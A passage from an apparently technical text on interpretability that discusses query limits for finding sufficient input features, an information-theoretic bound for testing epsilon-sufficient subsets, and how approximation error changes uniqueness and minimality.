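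The number of features also matters for images. With 800 queries about a photograph of an astronaut, an explanation based on about 60 regions located the face, while one based on about 10,000 pixels did not. With 300 queries, quality declined as the number of regions approached 150 and collapsed near 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute the collapse to the limit on information. But a regression would also do poorly near 300 regions, where the unknown weights begin to outnumber the observations, so this experiment cannot separate the two causes.

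The weighted sum is a strong assumption. When Karakaya and Ercetin added interactions between features, both regression methods kept making errors even without noise. The assumption fails badly for the model that compares two shirts. Suppose both shirts are white and the fill is black. The output is 1 when exactly one shirt is visible and 0 otherwise, so over random masks the best-fitting weight of each shirt is zero, no matter how many queries are made.

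The limit also applies to recovering one particular set of features. If several subsets are sufficient, finding any one of them may take fewer queries.

### Nearly sufficient subsets

Since no finite sample can establish the exact equality in general, a practical test has to allow some error. A subset is **ε-sufficient** if it lacks at most ε bits of the shared information:

I(X;R|X_S) ≤ ε

For a model's output, one can confirm this without estimating either mutual information. Train a predictor Q that sees only the visible features, as L2X does, and measure its average message length on new inputs. The expected length is at least H(R|X_S), so

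I(X;R|X_S) ≤ E[ log₂ (1/Q(R|X_S)) ] − H(R|X)

The last term is zero for a deterministic model and can otherwise be computed from the model's output probabilities. The predictor is trained on inputs with hidden features, so the fill values only need to mark which features are hidden. This holds for a fixed subset, but if a selector picks features separately for each input, the predictor must also be unable to infer the model's output from which features were picked.

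Sampling error is manageable because the test needs only an average. McAllester and Stratos give the standard margin of error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For example, if Q never assigns a probability below 1/1,024, no message exceeds 10 bits. If messages then average 0.08 bits over 100,000 new inputs, the margin is 0.04 bits at 95% confidence. For a deterministic model, the subset of the input therefore lacks at most 0.12 bits of information about the output.

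The test works in only one direction, because a long average message may mean either that the subset lacks information or that the predictor is poor. For a set of reference photographs, H(R|X) is unknown, and a second predictor that sees the whole input can only overestimate it. Subtracting that overestimate could make the shortfall look smaller than it is.

Some conclusions about sufficient subsets survive the approximation and others do not:

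| If X_S is sufficient | If X_S is ε-sufficient |
|---|---|
| Every larger subset is sufficient | Every larger subset is ε-sufficient |
| It determines a deterministic model's output | The best prediction from it is wrong for at most a share ε/2 of inputs |
| It lacks at most I(X;T\|R) bits about the relevant content T | It lacks at most I(X;T\|R) + ε bits |
| It contains the unique Markov boundary, if every combination of values can occur | It need not contain it |
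| It determines a deterministic model's output for every input that can occur | It may fail for rare inputs |

Allowing even a tiny error removes uniqueness, because either of the two patches that differ in one photograph in a million is then enough. An explanation can also fail on rare inputs, such as the lender's applicants with a fraud alert, so some researchers prefer probabilistic guarantees for each input.

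Minimality also depends on the chosen ε. A patch that adds 0.01 bits about the output and 8 bits of irrelevant detail belongs in the explanation if ε is 0.005 but not if it is 0.02. In greedy deletion, small losses add up by the chain rule. If each of 100 deletions loses 0.01 bits, the final subset has lost 1 bit, which can be all the information about a yes-or-no output. Each candidate subset's information about the output therefore has to be within ε bits of the whole input's, not just of the previous subset's.
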